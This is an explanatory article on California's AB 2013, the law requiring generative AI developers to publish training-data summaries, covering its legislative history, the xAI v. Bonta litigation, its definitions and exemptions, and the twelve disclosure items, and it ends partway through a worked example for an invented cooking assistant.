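# California's AB 2013: Training Data Disclosure for Generative AI

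## How the law was passed and challenged in court

AB 2013 (California Assembly Bill 2013 of 2024) is a California law that requires developers of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video, to post a summary of the data they trained it on. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2024, and the requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. It forms sections 3110 and 3111 of the state's Civil Code. The final text, *Generative artificial intelligence* (California Legislature, 2024), requires developers to post the summary on their own websites and cover twelve listed topics. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. Three days before it took effect, xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded and that makes the Grok models, sued to block it. As of late November 2026, a federal appeals court had heard argument in the case, *xAI v. Bonta*, but had not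 ruled.

### What training data is and why it stays hidden

Training data is the text, images, audio and other material from which an AI model learns. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a filing in the lawsuit, describes how developers usually train a model. Engineers first remove duplicates and incomplete records, then convert the material into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, characters or phrases. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous number of tokens and learns to predict which one comes next. This takes thousands of graphics processors, weeks of computing and millions of dollars. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, better set of examples that people have chosen or labelled.

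What the model can do later depends heavily on the data used at these stages, but the finished model contains no list of that data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, explains that a model stores what it has learned in the connections of a neural network, and that every piece of training data influences every connection. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, reportedly had more than 1.7 trillion connections. The staff concluded that a developer must retrain the model from scratch to remove some of the data. Outsiders therefore cannot identify a model's sources by inspecting it. In KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that an ingredients list is sometimes much easier to work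 with than tasting the finished dish and guessing.

Developers copy much of their training data from the open web with automatic programs called crawlers. They also buy ready-made datasets, license private collections and extract data from other companies' software. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the categories OpenAI names in its own California summary: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

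Synthetic data is data that a developer generates, often with another model, instead of collecting it from the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has presented it as a way around a coming shortage of human writing. But a model trained on another model's output can learn its mistakes and pass them on. The Assembly committee's staff cited an experiment in which each model in a chain was trained on the output of the one before, and the tenth responded to a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits.

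Some sources of training data are awkward to disclose. In 2024 the legislature's analysts quoted reporting by The New York Times that managers at Meta had discussed gathering copyrighted material from across the internet even if lawsuits followed, and had considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get long works. According to the same reporting, OpenAI and Google had transcribed YouTube videos, possibly infringing the creators' copyrights. LAION-5B, a common image dataset, was built by automatic scraping. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 entries in it that they suspected were child sexual abuse material, and third parties later confirmed many of them.

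Developers have given various reasons for disclosing little about their training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to explain how it had built the training set, citing competition and safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), another staff analysis of the bill, quotes the *Harvard Data Science Review* as saying that many companies keep no record of what is in their data, even internally, because they are afraid of finding personal information and copyrighted work there. xAI argues that if it named its sources, competitors would acquire the ones they lacked, so it binds employees to confidentiality and limits access to the datasets to people who need them. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that fears imitation and one that fears a copyright suit will both publish as little as they can.

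### The bill in the legislature

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat from Thousand Oaks and a former engineer, introduced AB 2013 in the State Assembly on January 31, 2024. She was an unlikely person to take on the technology industry, because TechNet, which lobbies for large technology companies, had named her its Legislator of the Year in 2017. By her own account, in a CalMatters article carried by KQED, she became interested in the issue at a meeting of state legislators where a doctors' group talked about using AI in dispensing medication. It was unclear whether such systems were biased, because companies did not have to disclose their training data, and this made her think of a drug trial that tested only white suburban men.

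Her formal statement to the committees was more general. She wrote that consumer confidence in AI had not kept up with the industry's use of it, and that documenting the training data would let people judge whether to trust a system, compare it with competing ones, or work around its weaknesses.

Her supporters wanted other things from the bill. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, hoped it would expose datasets that companies had assembled illegally or unethically, and cited Clearview AI, which scraped social media to build a database of almost 20 billion images. The Concept Art Association saw the bill as a first step against what it called a predatory model of acquiring data. The California Labor Federation argued that workers should know what data was used to train software that helps decide whom to hire and how to rate employees. The final text doesn't state a purpose, so these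 analyses and letters are the main evidence of what the bill was for, and they give several different purposes.

The bill itself changed a good deal on the way. As the California Legislature first printed it, it was short and very broad.

| | Introduced, January 31, 2024 | Final text, September 28, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that generates content and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Generative AI only |
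| Releases covered | No starting date | Releases and substantial modifications since January 1, 2022 |
| When to publish | By January 1, 2026 | By January 1, 2026, and again before each later release or substantial modification |
| Level of detail | A description of each dataset | A "high-level summary" of the datasets |
| Topics | Five, plus a statement on synthetic data | Twelve, synthetic data among them |
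| Exemptions | None | Systems solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on April 30, after amendments had more than doubled the list of topics. The committee worried that answers revealing nothing individually might together let a competitor infer exactly what a developer had trained on. It therefore changed the requirement from describing "each dataset" to providing a summary, so developers could describe their datasets together and in general terms.

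The bill still covered AI of every kind when the California Senate Judiciary Committee took it up on June 25. It also required sample values from the data and the last date on which the developer had used it. Both requirements were later dropped, and the bill was narrowed to generative AI. The law therefore does not cover a program that scores job applicants or recommends a dose of medicine but generates no content, although the labor federation and Irwin herself had been talking about programs of roughly that sort.

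Most of the opposition came from a coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which asked for four changes. First, it wanted the bill to define "training" more clearly and cover only high-risk systems. Committee staff suggested a tighter definition but did not take up the high-risk idea. Second, the coalition objected that the definition of "developer" was overbroad and vague. Staff replied that it was broad but not vague. Third, the coalition wanted to exempt systems already in use. Staff saw no reason for a consumer protection bill to leave out products that consumers already had, but they conceded that developers might have no record of when they had first and last used a given dataset. The 2022 starting date in the final text gives the industry part of what it wanted. Fourth, the coalition asked for a clause ruling out private lawsuits, which staff thought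 was unnecessary.

The coalition had two further objections that persisted after the bill became law. One concerned trade secrets. Ronak Daylami of the Chamber told the Assembly committee that the selection of data for a particular model is itself proprietary. In Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, a supporter asks why the industry announces every licensing deal if training data is such a secret. That is a fair point about licensed data, but it hardly applies to the sources that companies do not announce.

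The coalition also objected that the information would do little good, because knowing what a model was trained on does not tell a buyer how well it will perform a particular task. This is a real problem for Irwin's idea that consumers could use the information to compare products. It matters much less to Oakland Privacy's reason for supporting the bill, since people whose photographs are in a dataset may want to know that regardless of how well the model performs.

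Oakland Privacy warned that without rules on format, developers might publish documents so technical that only a trained engineer could use them. The final text sets no format. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill outright, complained that the words "but not be limited to" before the list left companies unsure what the state expected. The legislature kept those words, and xAI repeated the complaint in its lawsuit.

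The votes were never close. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the bill, reported votes of 8–1 in the Assembly privacy committee and later 10–1 in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The full Assembly passed it on May 20 with eight votes against, though sources differ on the number in favor. KQED reported 56, while Tech Policy Press' *California Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024) lists 52. After the bill was narrowed, the Senate approved the final version 38–0 and the Assembly 75–0, according to Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*.

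### xAI v. Bonta

xAI filed its complaint on December 29, 2025, in the federal district court for the Central District of California. The defendant is Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and to bar the attorney general permanently from enforcing it, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) summarized the suit. The next day it posted a limited summary anyway, as a precaution, and maintains that this gives away no trade secrets.

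On January 16, 2026, xAI moved for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. xAI argues that forcing it to publish trade secrets takes its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the state is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague because the text does not define "dataset" or specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

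The state filed its opposition on February 2, and Judge Jesus Bernal heard argument on February 23. He then asked the state for a further filing, which arrived four days later, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI complained that the state had still not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement action, Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reports. California argued that xAI lacked standing, which in federal court requires an actual or threatened injury that the court can remedy. Bernal disagreed and found the threat of enforcement credible, because xAI had published a partial summary and plainly wanted to publish no more, and the state would not rule out taking action against it.

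He denied the injunction all the same, in an order of March 4 (some accounts date it March 5). To see what that decided, it helps to have the test in view. A preliminary injunction comes before any trial, often before the two sides have exchanged evidence, and so the party asking for one carries the burden. By the account in xAI's own motion, it had to show four things:

1. a substantial likelihood that it would win the case in the end;
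2. a substantial threat of irreparable injury in the meantime;
3. that this injury outweighed the harm an injunction would do to the state;
4. that an injunction was in the public interest.

xAI failed at the first. Bernal wrote that it had shown a "distinct possibility" of prevailing, in words that MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes, and a distinct possibility is less than a likelihood. PPC Land connects the phrase with the First Amendment claim, where xAI came closest. Elsewhere the company's problem was largely a lack of particulars. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's remark that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that it had carried its "heavy burden".

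The order does not establish that AB 2013 is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). The court found that one challenger, xAI, had not proved enough by early March 2026. xAI can still gather evidence, identify its secrets to the court more precisely, and win at trial on the same three claims. Similarly, an injunction would have suspended enforcement without striking down the law.

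xAI took the denial to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The appeal dates from March 17, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law. Bernal later paused the case in his own court to wait for the result. xAI filed its opening brief in mid-May, calling his decision "flawed from top to bottom", in the words that Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California answered on July 15, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* gives the gist of its case: the law advances an important governmental interest in transparency to the public.

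A week later, several groups that are not parties to the case filed amicus ("friend of the court") briefs. In its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed First Amendment test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, also supporting California. CAIDP joined with AI researchers to argue that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. In a passage quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warn that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions used to grade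 it.

xAI replied on September 4, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which is a natural question about a law whose list of topics is open-ended. As of November 28 the court had published no decision, Popular AI reported, and AB 2013 remained in effect. The appeal concerns only the temporary relief, so a win for xAI would still leave the three claims for Bernal's court to decide, though a published opinion on which First Amendment test applies would bind him when he does.

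## Who must publish a summary, and for which systems since 2022

xAI is an easy case. By xAI's own account it began building models in the spring of 2023 and gave Grok-1 a limited public release that November. Grok-2 came out the following August, and xAI released both Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, one in February and the other in July. All four came out after January 1, 2022, and the public can use them. Coverage is much harder to settle for a company that stopped offering a model before the law took effect, or for a small firm that downloads somebody else's model and trains it a little further. The answers depend on six definitions in section 3110 of the Civil Code and on one very long sentence at the start of section 3111. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces both sections in full.

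### The six definitions

AB 2013 defines "artificial intelligence" as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter. TechNet and its allies complained, in a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in June 2024, that the bill could capture even regression models, which fit a line or curve to data. They asked for wording about "varying levels of autonomy". The bill already contained nearly those words by then, and it is not obvious that they exclude much. The complaint became mostly moot in August, when the legislature limited the disclosure duty to generative AI.

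"Generative artificial intelligence" is AI that can produce "derived synthetic content", such as text, pictures, video or sound, that imitates the structure and characteristics of its training data. In an Assembly staff example included in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), Netflix uses predictive AI to suggest a show, while ChatGPT uses generative AI to write a paragraph. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a language model is still generative AI even if a company uses it only to sort letters into categories. A telephone menu that plays recorded answers according to hand-written rules is not generative AI, because it has no training data to imitate.

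AB 2013 defines a "developer" as an individual, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system meant for the public. A hobbyist can therefore be a developer, and so can a city that builds a chatbot for its residents. The definition does not include federal agencies.

Affiliates (broadly, companies under common ownership or control) and a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public. A developer therefore does not have to publish a summary for a model built solely for its sister companies or for a hospital's medical staff. The exclusion for medical staff is odd given the bill's origins, since Irwin first became interested in the subject through software that helps dispense medication.

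Until August 2024 the bill referred to use "by a third party for free or for a fee", which plainly included use by corporate customers. It is less clear whether such a customer is a member of the public, and this matters to developers that sell only to businesses. The two listed exclusions suggest that the legislature meant everyone else to count as the public. But section 3111 applies only to systems that are "publicly available", and a tool built for a single client hardly fits that description.

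"Substantial modification" means a new version, new release or other update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". Anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and an existing developer who does so must post documentation again. Section 3110 sets no standard for what is material, and law firms disagree about which changes must be material. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* applies the requirement to the whole list, so a new version counts only if it changes the system materially. Mintz (2026) counts any new version or release, and treats other material changes as a separate category. Perkins Coie's reading seems better, because the words "other update" imply that versions and releases are updates too. On Mintz's reading, a release that only fixed a spelling mistake would need new documentation. A company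 like xAI, which updates its existing models between major releases, could then have to post many more times.

Under AB 2013, to "train" a system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer". Testing measures how well a model performs, and validating compares versions of it during development. Neither normally changes the model. In April 2024 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that these activities are not fundamental to training. They suggested defining fine-tuning and borrowing another bill's definition of training, which was exposing AI to data to alter the relationship between its inputs and outputs, but the legislature did neither.

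The definition oddly omits pre-training, which uses by far the most data. Pre-training is presumably still covered, because the word "includes" adds the listed activities to the ordinary meaning of "train" rather than replacing it. A developer that tests its model on a collection of exam questions must therefore count those questions among its training data.

Section 3111 also uses two different terms for the data it covers. The duty concerns data used "to train" a system, but the summary must describe the datasets "used in the development" of it. xAI argues that developers use far more datasets in development than in training, and that it cannot tell which datasets the state wants described. Judge Bernal did not resolve the question. In an excerpt of his order published in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy,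 a blog mostly by law professors, he wrote that the answer would require more evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the two terms.

The last definition, "synthetic data generation", does not affect who must publish, but it determines what one of the twelve items means. The law defines it as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This fits older techniques well, such as making a fictional patient register with the same spread of ages as a real one. It is harder to apply when a developer asks a language model to write ten thousand mathematics problems, because the seed data could be the prompt, a few sample problems, or all of the model's training data.

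### Free services, small developers and open models

A developer must publish a summary when it makes a system "publicly available to Californians for use". The law does not define this phrase. It presumably excludes a tool that a company keeps for its own employees, and it probably includes a trial version that anyone can sign up for. The duty applies wherever the developer is based, so a company in Paris has it if Californians can use its chatbot. It also applies whether the system is free or paid, as Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) notes.

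AB 2013 sets no minimum revenue, number of users or amount of computing, so a student who puts a small image generator on the web has the same duty as OpenAI. Goodwin points out that the legislature did include a size threshold in Senate Bill 942, a companion law that requires watermarking and detection tools only for large AI systems. The industry coalition's proposal to cover only high-risk systems would have exempted some small developers, but based on what their software does rather than their size. For example, it would have exempted software that performs a narrow procedural task, regardless of who made it.

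AB 2013 also has no general exemption for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A developer might argue that a file of parameters is only a component, and that the law covers a "system or service". This argument looks weak because section 3110 defines AI broadly and a model that anyone may download is clearly publicly available. An exemption would also have made little sense in a law about training data, since publishing the parameters does not reveal the data's sources.

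### The three exemptions

A developer need not post a summary for a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity". The term comes from California's consumer privacy law, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out its meaning:

- the ability of networks and information systems to detect security incidents that compromise personal information;
- the ability of businesses to detect security incidents, to resist malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions, and to help prosecute those responsible;
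- the ability of businesses to ensure people's physical safety.

AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. It takes its definition of "security and integrity" from the California Consumer Privacy Act, but extends it from businesses to any developer or user. A model that only writes reports on suspected network intrusions would qualify, but a general chatbot used by a security team would not, because security is not its sole purpose.

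Systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace are similarly exempt. The last exemption is for systems that a developer builds for national security, military or defense purposes and offers only to a federal entity. A company that also sold the system to a state police force would lose the exemption.

The April 2024 bill had only the security exemption, and the Senate added the other two in June. Those two probably exempt very few developers, because a system that only a federal entity can use is already unavailable to the public, and the public rarely uses software that flies airliners. The exemptions have mattered more in court, where xAI argues that they discriminate by viewpoint.

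### The dates, with four invented systems

The opening sentence of section 3111 required developers to post a summary online by January 1, 2026. After that date, a developer must post before each time it makes a covered system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The words "released on or after January 1, 2022" follow the references to both the system and the modification, and presumably apply to each.

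The cut-off depends on when the developer released the system, not on the age of the data. If a developer trained a model released in March 2022 on web pages crawled in 2016, the summary has to cover those pages. Goodwin advises developers to document their use of datasets from January 1, 2022, onward, which would leave earlier use of data for such a model undocumented. The firm expects the cut-off to include a broad range of AI systems, if not most. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so few well-known generative products predate the cut-off.

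The table applies the sentence to four imaginary systems.

| System | Summary required? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2021 and never changed | No | Nothing |
| Released in 2021, retrained in 2023, still on offer | Yes, by January 1, 2026, if the retraining changed it materially | Whether the summary must cover the data from 2021 |
| Released in 2023, withdrawn in 2025 | Uncertain | Whether the first deadline applies to a system that nobody can use any more |
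| Open model that a small firm fine-tunes and releases in 2026 | Very probably, before release | Whether the firm must describe the original model's data |

For the retrained system, the developer must document the data it used to train "the generative artificial intelligence system or service". That wording seems to cover the whole system, including data used before 2022. The old data still affects how the 2023 version behaves, so a user who wants to judge that version has as much reason to ask about the old data as about the new, even if the developer added only a little data and had gone years without having to disclose the rest.

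The withdrawn system is the most difficult of the four. Section 3111 applies when a system "is made" publicly available, in the present tense, and by January 2026 nobody was making this one available. Nor did consumers need the information to choose a product. But section 3111 lists exemptions, and discontinued products are not among them. In its motion, xAI assumes a broad reading, complaining that the law compels disclosures about all models released since 2022, including those that consumers no longer use regularly. But a model with few users is still available to them, and xAI had a reason to read the law broadly because it was trying to show that the law demands more than it needs to.

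### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Suppose the small firm in the table fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 examples of tenant-landlord disputes and offers the result free to renters in Fresno. Under section 3110, a firm that substantially modifies a model is a developer, and the definition of substantial modification includes the results of fine-tuning. Lawyers have mostly read the section as covering firms that fine-tune, with varying confidence. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) warns that modifying a third party's model can trigger the duty. Mintz states without qualification that any organization that fine-tunes a system must comply. Goodwin, more cautiously, says the definition could extend the law to a vast range of businesses that use the leading models in their products.

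Before the Assembly's final vote in August 2024, legislative staff wrote to members that the Senate's amendments limited the duty to original developers, "even if a third party further trains the system through fine-tuning". The versions of the bill on the CalMatters page contradict this analysis. The August 19 amendments, which the staff were describing, added a definition of substantial modification that includes fine-tuning. The Assembly had the staff analysis when it passed the bill unanimously.

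The staff may have meant only that an original developer does not have to describe data that someone else adds later. The text supports that reading, because section 3111 concerns data used "by the developer". If each firm describes only the data it used, most of the conflict disappears. A court would normally start with the enacted words and turn to a staff analysis only if it found them ambiguous, so a fine-tuner that relied on the analysis and published nothing would be taking a considerable risk.

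The Fresno firm must describe its own 5,000 examples, but it is less clear whether it must also describe the original model's data. The firm did not train anything on that data, but the data was "used in the development" of the system that renters now have. The firm may have no way to find out what the data was. Goodwin warns that checking licenses or looking for personal information may be practically infeasible for developers who build on pretrained models, particularly those from open-source communities. The firm could describe its own data and link to the original developer's summary, but no provision of AB 2013 makes this sufficient. Sometimes there will be no summary to link to, for instance if the original model dates from 2021.

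Other businesses train nothing. They connect an app to another company's model and write instructions for it. Perkins Coie thinks firms that integrate their products with existing systems may be affected. Read literally, the law would make such a firm a developer, because it designs or produces a generative service for the public. The firm would have no training data to report unless it had tested the app on a set of sample questions, since testing counts as training. xAI asked the district court about two related cases: systems that a company licenses, and other developers' systems that it incorporates and optimizes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's excerpt, Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had either kind of system.

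### Is the law retroactive?

For most systems, AB 2013 is not retroactive in the sense courts generally use, which is that a law attaches new legal consequences to acts already complete when it passed. A developer violates AB 2013 by failing to post a summary when one is due, and the first deadline came fifteen months after the governor signed the bill. Nobody is liable for having trained a model in secret in 2022, or for having published nothing about it in 2023. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected in 2024 that the bill applied retroactively, and Goodwin calls 2022 the law's "retroactive cutoff", which is fair in everyday speech. A rule that all food on sale from next January must carry a label would work in much the same way, since it would cover food already on the shelf.

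Whether the law covers systems withdrawn before 2026 affects how retroactive it is. If a developer could escape the duty by withdrawing its model before then, the law only sets a condition on continuing to offer the model. If the duty covers withdrawn models too, a developer that released one in 2023 has an obligation it can no longer avoid, which is much closer to retroactivity in the legal sense. Courts usually presume that a statute applies only to the future unless the legislature has clearly provided otherwise, so they have some reason to prefer the reading that excludes withdrawn systems.

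xAI raises retroactivity in its motion as part of its claim that the state is taking its property. It began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before the bill existed, and expected California to go on protecting them as trade secrets. The 2022 date in itself does xAI no harm, because the company had no models then. Its point is strongest for Grok-1, which it released almost three months before Irwin introduced the bill. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out after the governor had signed it, although xAI may well have trained them partly on data that it gathered earlier.

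### When the records are missing

The law reaches back to 2022, which is a practical problem because some developers cannot identify the data they used. Perkins Coie expects that reconstructing this information may take substantial time and effort, especially if a developer did not keep the data or document it well. xAI told the court that the cost is higher for older models.

Under the June 17, 2024 version of the bill, the summary for any system released before 2025 needed to use only information "reasonably available" to the developer. A developer that could not find the information would describe how it had searched and state that the information was not reasonably available. The August amendments removed this clause and added the 2022 cut-off. Developers of systems from before 2022 became fully exempt, while developers of systems from 2022 to 2024 could no longer rely on the clause if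 their records were incomplete. Senate staff described the August amendments as relaxing the documentation requirements, which is true of most of the changes but not of the clause's removal for this second group.

The final text still lets a developer state the number of data points in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing, and answer several of the twelve items with a yes or no. It allows no such flexibility for the date the developer first used a dataset, which the Assembly committee's staff had singled out as something companies might never have recorded.

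A developer in this position can reconstruct what it can from contracts, code and its engineers' memories, and label its estimates. It can also voluntarily do what the June version would have required, and publish an account of its search and the remaining gaps. This would not protect it legally, and the state could reply that the legislature considered that arrangement and removed it from the bill. It is still better than publishing nothing or presenting guesses as fact. Goodwin recommends an internal audit of every system that a company has released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, although an audit can only find records that somebody kept. It also recommends keeping a registry of datasets from then on, which will help with the next model.

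## The twelve items in a summary and how much detail they require

A developer must describe its training data under twelve items. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* gives their current wording. Some items require a short description, others a number or a date, and a developer can apparently answer about half with little more than a yes or no. The right-hand column of the table lists what the wording does not seem to require. No court has confirmed that reading item by item, and for the first two items it is debatable.

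| Item | What the developer must state | What it can apparently leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sources or owners of the datasets | Individual works, authors and web addresses |
| 2 | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | How much each dataset helped |
| 3 | The number of data points, in general ranges if it prefers, with estimates for datasets that keep changing | Exact totals |
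| 4 | The types of data points: types of labels for labelled data, general characteristics for the rest | Samples of the data |
| 5 | Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Which works, who owns them and whether the owners agreed |
| 6 | Whether it bought or licensed the datasets | Prices and terms |
| 7 | Whether they include personal information | Whose, what kind and how much |
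| 8 | Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Which groups of people |
| 9 | Whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose | The methods and software |
| 10 | The period of collection, and whether collection continues | When people created the material |
| 11 | The dates of first use in development | The dates of last use |
| 12 | Whether it used, or continuously uses, synthetic data generation | The reasons, the quantity and the model that produced the data |

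Item 1 covers sources "or" owners, so a company that copied pictures from a photo-sharing site can presumably name the site instead of the photographers. How specific the name must be is less clear. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI argues in its complaint that developers cannot tell whether "the Internet" is enough or whether they must name, for example, the Library of Congress. "The Internet" is probably too little, since almost every developer could write the same thing. But "public websites, mainly news sites and discussion forums" is a summary in the ordinary sense, and the text does not seem to rule it out.

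Item 2 raises the same problem. In its motion, xAI asks whether it must reveal its internal strategies for valuing individual datasets or can just state that the data makes its models more effective. The first reading seems too demanding, because the item concerns how the datasets serve the system's purpose, not how the company ranks them. The second would allow a statement that applies to any training data. A developer could avoid both by writing something like "court opinions help the model answer legal questions".

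Item 4 oddly defines "types of data points" in a labelled dataset as the types of labels. If a company trains a model on X-rays that radiologists have marked "fracture" or "no fracture", item 4, read literally, requires it to say that the labels record fractures, but not that the pictures are X-rays. Most companies would mention the X-rays anyway, and their answer to item 2 would probably reveal them.

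Items 10 and 11 cover when the data was collected and first used, not when its contents were created. If a crawler copied a 1998 newspaper article in 2024, the collection date is 2024. Section 3111 does not specify who must have collected the data, so a developer that licenses a dataset in 2025 that was compiled between 2015 and 2020 should apparently report 2015 to 2020 under item 10 and 2025 or later under item 11.

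The only voluntary disclosure on the list is in item 12, which says a developer "may" explain why it needed synthetic data. Synthetic datasets are still datasets, so the other eleven items apply to them too. If a developer used another company's model to write training examples, item 12 doesn't require it to name the model, but item 1 may, because the model is the source of the data.

For all twelve items, a developer can describe its datasets together, because the legislature dropped the original requirement to describe each one separately. This saves developers a great deal of work but makes their answers much less informative. A company could answer "yes" to item 6 if it licensed all of its datasets, or if it licensed one out of fifty and scraped the rest.

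### Copyright and personal information

Under item 5, developers must state whether their data includes anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. For nearly every large model, the answer is yes. American copyright protects an original work from the moment someone writes it down or records it, even without registration, so anyone who copies a large part of the web copies a great deal of protected material. A bare "yes" does not reveal which of the three kinds of protection applies or whether anyone gave permission. A developer would give the same answer whether it bought a newspaper's archive or took a novelist's book from a pirate site. The item is informative mainly in the rare case where a developer can state that all its data is in the public domain.

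xAI objects that item 5 never specifies whether a yes or no is sufficient. The wording suggests that it is. Item 9 also begins with "whether", but the legislature added that the answer must include the purpose of any cleaning, and it added nothing similar to item 5. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of a later bill, also describes section 3111 as requiring a summary of "whether" the datasets include protected data. That is only a committee describing existing law in passing, so a court would probably give it little weight. Popular AI takes the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary may give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

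Items 7 and 8 use two terms defined in section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act. The act defines personal information as information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly. A consumer is a California resident. The act's examples include names, email addresses, purchase records, fingerprints, browsing history, location, employment history, and inferences about a person's preferences or character.

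AB 2013 apparently also borrows the definition's exclusions, because they are in the same subdivision. The most important exclusion is for publicly available information, which includes government records, information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, and information from widely distributed media. So a customer's home address in a leaked file is personal information, but a chef's name on her own public blog is not.

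A developer that trained only on public web pages would take a risk by answering no to item 7 if its crawl was large. A large crawl will almost certainly include something that nobody lawfully published, and one such page is enough to make the answer yes. Answering no would also mislead most readers if the pages contain millions of names, since few readers are likely to know about the exclusion.

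Aggregate consumer information describes a group or category of consumers, contains no individual identities, and cannot reasonably be linked to a consumer or household, including through a device. A table showing the share of adults in each county who bake bread would qualify, but a file of individual records with the names removed would not, because the act excludes de-identified individual records. The act also excludes de-identified information from the definition of personal information, so a developer could train on a million properly de-identified medical records and truthfully answer no to the items on personal information and aggregate consumer information. The developer would still have to account for the records under the other items, but a general summary might describe them only as "licensed health data".

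### A summary for an invented cooking assistant

Suppose a company called Saltbox releases an assistant in March 2026 that writes recipes and draws pictures of the finished dishes. Saltbox trained the model from scratch, so the example doesn't raise the question of whose data a fine-tuner must describe. It used six datasets. The last two columns of the table count tokens. Each photograph counts as 256 tokens, assuming that the model divides it into 256 patches and treats each patch as a token.

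| Dataset | Records | Tokens per record | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages about food | 40,000,000 | 800 | 32 billion |
| Photographs from a picture agency, with the dish and cuisine as labels | 2,000,000 | 256 | 512 million |
| Recipes from 400 American cookbooks of the 1920s and earlier | 60,000 | 300 | 18 million |
| Conversations with invited testers | 500,000 | 600 | 300 million |
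| Rows of a market survey on what households in each county cook | 3,000 | 20 | 60,000 |
| Questions and answers that another company's model wrote from 5,000 of the old recipes | 1,000,000 | 200 | 200 million |
| Total | 43,563,000 | | about 33 billion |

Saltbox could publish the following summary, in the order of the twelve items:

1. Our data comes from public websites about food, a commercial picture agency, old cookbooks, invited testers, a market research firm and a language model made by another company.
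2. The web pages and cookbooks teach the model how people write recipes, and the photographs teach it what dishes look like. The conversations show it how people ask for help. The survey helps it suggest dishes that are popular locally, and the generated answers help it explain substitutions.
3. We used between 10 million and 100 million records, counting each page, photograph, recipe, conversation, survey row and question as one. The number of conversations is an estimate because we are still collecting them.
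4. The photographs have labels for dish and cuisine. The rest is unlabelled text in English and Spanish, apart from the survey, which is a table of percentages.
5. Yes, some of the data is under copyright.
6. We licensed the photographs and bought the survey. We did not buy or license the other datasets.
7. Yes, the data includes personal information.
8. Yes, it includes aggregate consumer information.
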